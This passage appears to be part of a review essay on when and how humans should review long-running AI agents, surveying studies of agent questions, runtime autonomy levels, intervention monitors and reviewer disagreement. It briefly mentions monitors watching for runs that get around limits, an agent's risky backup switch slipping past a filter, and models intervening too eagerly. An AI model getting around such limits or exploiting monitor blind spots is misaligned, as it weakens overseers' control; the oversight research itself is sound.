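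Bainbridge's operators needed to know the current state of the plant, and a supervisor may learn much of the equivalent by answering an agent's questions. If the agent had asked about disk space on Saturday, the manager would have learned that the export had failed. The assumption that questions are only a burden is often reasonable, but it leaves out this benefit.

Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the agent and the overseer the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that raises one's reward raises the other's. The hard part is choosing a reward that reflects what the human cares about. In a small simulated world with lava, Overman and Bayati subtracted 50 from the reward for an unsafe move, 0.1 for each question and 0.1 for each check. The agent had learned its route before the lava appeared, and the overseer could only pick a safe move at random.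 After training, the pair avoided the lava completely, and each intervened about 28% of the time.

The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant acts on a vague instruction, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two language models, one playing the agent and the other the human, trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30. In risky situations, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the model playing the human checked 99.8% of the time, on average over ten training runs. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

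These results are excellent, but the problem was simplified. Each scenario had only two or three decision points on average, and its designers had already decided which situations were risky and how severe the harm would be. A question followed by a check always led to a safe next step, whereas real reviewers miss a lot. An agent trained this way would learn to ask about the shared folder only if the designers had counted overwriting other people's files as harmful in the training scenarios.

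### Adjusting autonomy while the agent runs

A system can adjust how much an agent may do as conditions change, instead of choosing individual review points. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent five levels of permission, called gears, and falls back to safer behaviour when certain events occur. In 10,000 simulated runs of an assembly cell with three robot arms and realistic fault sizes, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and detected them 3.5 times faster.

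The baseline missed almost everything, so it was easy to beat. The result is also about detecting faults, and it doesn't show whether a person would have made better decisions. A robot arm's position gives a monitor a steady reading to follow, and the migration had no comparable reading.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) tests a monitor that learns from complete trajectories when to intervene in a software task that is still under way. With a small coding agent, the monitor reduced token use by 34% and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. The benefit was mostly reduced computation, and the test involved no human reviewer.

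### Do people agree on when to intervene?

To score a system's timing, researchers need to know when a review was due. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted an agent during a 56-action attempt to fix a bug. Using the same written instructions, they marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. Only six actions got marks from two people, and none got marks from all three. Their agreement scored 0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

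The study was very small, with one trajectory and three people, one of whom misunderstood the task at first and had to start again. People would probably agree more about an agent about to delete customer records than about one struggling with a bug. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat one person's markings as the right answer.

Models may also differ from people in when they choose to step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models and people watched someone work through brain teasers and decided whether to intervene. The models intervened more often than people did (0.94 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1) and much earlier, about a quarter of the way through instead of three-quarters. A model that steps in this readily could overwhelm its supervisor with interruptions, although stepping in early isn't necessarily worse when an agent might destroy something.

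Researchers can measure how much review a system needs to reach a given standard without having to agree on the best moment for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. But to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### The moment and the question

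The four main systems differ in what they leave the reviewer to decide.

| System | What prompts a review | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Each action that the earlier filters don't let through | Whether the action is safe and the user authorized it |
| OpenAI's monitor | Signs that the run is getting around a limit | Whether the session should continue |
| *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* | A plan, a failure, a change of approach, or enough work | Whether a particular choice or conclusion is sound |
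| Overman and Bayati's game | The agent's learned decision to ask | Whether to accept the proposed action, change it or shut the agent down |

The review system for Codex comes closest to rewriting the question, because the agent works out what to ask from the plan and what it did. The other three systems apply a general question to whatever comes up. A general question can work well, as it did when auto mode stopped the upload to a public site. But switching to Thursday's backup was neither obviously dangerous nor an attempt to get around a limit. Auto mode might well have allowed it, in which case the manager would have received the same two row counts on Sunday.

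In *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent built engineering simulations and presented its work for review 134 times over 18 runs. A stand-in for the engineer approved the work 79.9% of the time and made 27 corrections. All the corrections concerned what the engineer wanted, such as the direction of a load, so a reviewer who checked only whether the software worked would have made none of them.

No published study appears to compare fixed checkpoints with ones revised during the task on the same long tasks. The Codex experiment compared reviews with no reviews. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) used scheduled pauses in one set of tests and pauses triggered by problems such as repeated tool failures in another, so its results can't show which works better. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares fixed with adaptive timing in 1,200 simulated conversations, but its interventions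 are automatic prompts that keep a chatbot in character, and each conversation lasts only 28 turns.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) combines the two approaches. The agent can request a review at any time, and a language model also reviews the work on a schedule, less often when the work is going well. This design makes sense for an agent that may not recognise its own mistakes, but a model still does the reviewing.

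The gap exists partly because there is little research on supervising long runs. When Chen and colleagues first collected 1,419 papers on long tasks, only 10 dealt mainly with why long runs fail and how to oversee them, and a targeted search raised the number to 103. Many agents in use also don't work alone long enough for a planned checkpoint to become obsolete. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.
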